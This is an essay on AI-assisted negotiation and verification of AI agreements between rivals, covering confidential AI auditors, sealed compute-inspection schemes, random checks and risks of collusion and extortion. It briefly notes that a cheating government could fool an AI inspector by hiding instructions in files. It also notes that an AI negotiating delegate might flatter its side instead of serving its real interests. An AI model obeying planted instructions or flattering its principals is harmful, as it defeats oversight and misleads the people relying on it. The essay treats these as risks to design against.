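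A mediator can't remove every reason to lie. Suppose one company would delay its next model for $40 million and another would pay up to $50 million for the delay. The first may ask for $60 million and the second may offer $30 million, so the mediator finds no deal even though one exists. A theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite shows that, under fairly general conditions, no bargaining system can find every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy when both sides keep their true values private. Forethought accepts this limit and hopes to make lying rarely worthwhile.

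A deal may also need to compensate the side that is behind. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the weaker competitor gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing because each side loses something by breaking it, but whether it works depends on how far ahead the leader is.

Other bargains need inspectors. If breaking an agreement would gain a company $1 billion and getting caught would cost it $2 billion, a 30% chance of detection wouldn't deter it, because the expected penalty is only $600 million. A 95% chance would raise the expected penalty to $1.9 billion, which is enough. Countries have no court that could impose such a fine, so the main penalty would be that the other side starts racing again. Inspectors would have to catch a country cheating before it gained a decisive lead.

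AI companies and governments also have secrets that they would never show a rival's inspectors. Forethought proposes a confidential AI auditor. The two sides would agree on a list of questions, and the auditor would read one side's private records, answer only those questions and then delete its copy. A regulator could use a similar auditor to check the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, without learning how to speed up AI research.

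Confidential inspection would also avoid much of the problem in the race models. An ordinary inspection might reveal that two rivals were almost level, which would be dangerous if the agreement later collapsed, because each might then race harder. An auditor that reported only whether each side had kept its promises would give both sides the information they needed to stop racing, while revealing much less about how close they were.

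### How an inspection might work

Arms control offers some encouraging precedents. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. But computers are harder to inspect than trucks. *If you can't trust, then verify* notes that the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design both could trust, because each feared the other's spies would tamper with it.

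Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way around this for two hostile governments:

1. Devices on a data centre's network cables record its traffic and send the rival a digital fingerprint of each record. The fingerprints don't reveal the contents, but they would no longer match if the owner changed a record.
2. The owner keeps the records, and the rival later picks some at random to check.
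3. The owner loads those records into a sealed group of computers inside the data centre. One computer comes from each side and one from a third party.
4. The computers repeat the original work, confirm that the records are genuine and check them against the rules.
5. An answer leaves the sealed area only if all the computers agree on it, and only in a form that both sides have approved, such as "complied" or "did not comply".

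Nuclear inspectors have used the same principle in devices that measure a warhead's radiation and display only a pass or a fail.

Random checks can catch even rare violations. If one in 1,000 of a data centre's computing jobs broke the rules, and inspectors could recognise a violation, checking 3,000 jobs at random would catch at least one about 95% of the time. The system would also need guards and sensors to ensure that nobody rewired the equipment or ran a secret job outside the system. And because a computer error can look like cheating, the two sides would need an agreed way to investigate before making accusations.

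### What exists so far

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that countries could verify compliance with many possible AI agreements without speculative new technology. It estimated that, with a serious effort, they could do this for data centre rules within a few years. That may be too slow, because the AI Futures Project now expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027.

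Engineers have started building parts of such a system. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's work on a pilot that monitors a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats some of their calculations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another design, which doesn't need a chip that both sides trust. A demonstration device should cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, so money is not the main obstacle at this stage.

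Anthropic has promised to build a prototype that proves which model produced a given output, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. An auditor could use it to check whether a company is running the same model that outsiders tested.

There are also early AI inspectors. Cankaya describes one by Hausenloy and Li, built on Claude, that uses measurements such as a computer's power use to judge whether the computer is training a model or running one. Another reads private files and can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Neither is ready to check compliance with a treaty, because a cheating government would try to fool the inspector, for example by hiding instructions to it in the files.

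Cryptography could eventually replace the sealed computers. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the private data involved. But in one demonstration that Cankaya cites, one chip took more than 13 minutes to prove a single pass of about 2,000 words or word fragments through a fairly small language model.

Independent tests will matter more than builders' descriptions of their own systems. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* outlines a sensible arrangement in which Lucid builds the system and a government-funded institute tries to break it. Lucid will not see the test plan in advance, and the results will be published even if they are bad.

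Negotiation tools are further behind. People can already try them on low-stakes questions, and Forethought suggests starting with office temperature. It acknowledges that nobody can yet provide the security high-stakes negotiations would require, or guarantee that a delegate would pursue its side's real interests instead of flattering it. A commenter on *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches*, a forum version of the article, added that if Claude handled one type of conflict badly, every negotiator built on it would too.

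### Who else could use these tools?

A tool that helps rivals cooperate can also help people conspire. Forethought warns that confidential negotiation could let companies fix prices or a small group plan a coup. Large groups usually find it much harder than small ones to agree on a plan, but that difficulty protects others from a bad plan only if small groups can't organise either. AI companies might use the same tool to agree on a safety delay or to divide up customers, and a regulator who couldn't see the negotiation would struggle to tell which they had done.

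Tools that make promises binding carry other dangers. Forethought fears a race to extort people through credible threats. A government that could program an AI system to carry out a threat automatically would be more frightening than one that might back down, so its rivals would want to bind themselves first. Countries could also lock in a choice too early. Suppose two governments let an AI system enforce a fixed division of the world's computing power for 50 years, then learn after five that it is unfair or unsafe. If the system worked as intended, they could not change the division. Expiry dates and a right to renegotiate would reduce this danger but would also make the promises less binding.

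Ordinary strategic advice raises a similar problem, because it is as useful for winning the race as for making it safe. A company head could use a forecasting tool to ask which safety tests to skip, when a rival will release its next model or how to defeat a new law. Forethought notes that if the tools give better answers when they use more computing power, the richest users could outmanoeuvre everyone else. Those users would include the frontier AI companies, which have more computing power than almost anyone.

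The advice could also be bad. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same race game as the human participants. The models followed very different strategies. Some could recite the rules but miscalculated the payoffs, and describing the game differently could change what a model did. A leader who asked one of them whether to race might get an answer that depended more on the model and the wording than on the situation.

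Wide access, which Forethought favours, is a good safeguard for tools that forecast dangers, check claims or verify promises. It is a less convincing safeguard for tools that track rivals, because a close and decisive race could become more dangerous if all the competitors knew each other's progress. A public forecasting service could publish estimates of how dangerous new models are but not rank companies by how close they are to the next breakthrough. However, the companies could still make that ranking themselves and have a strong incentive to try.
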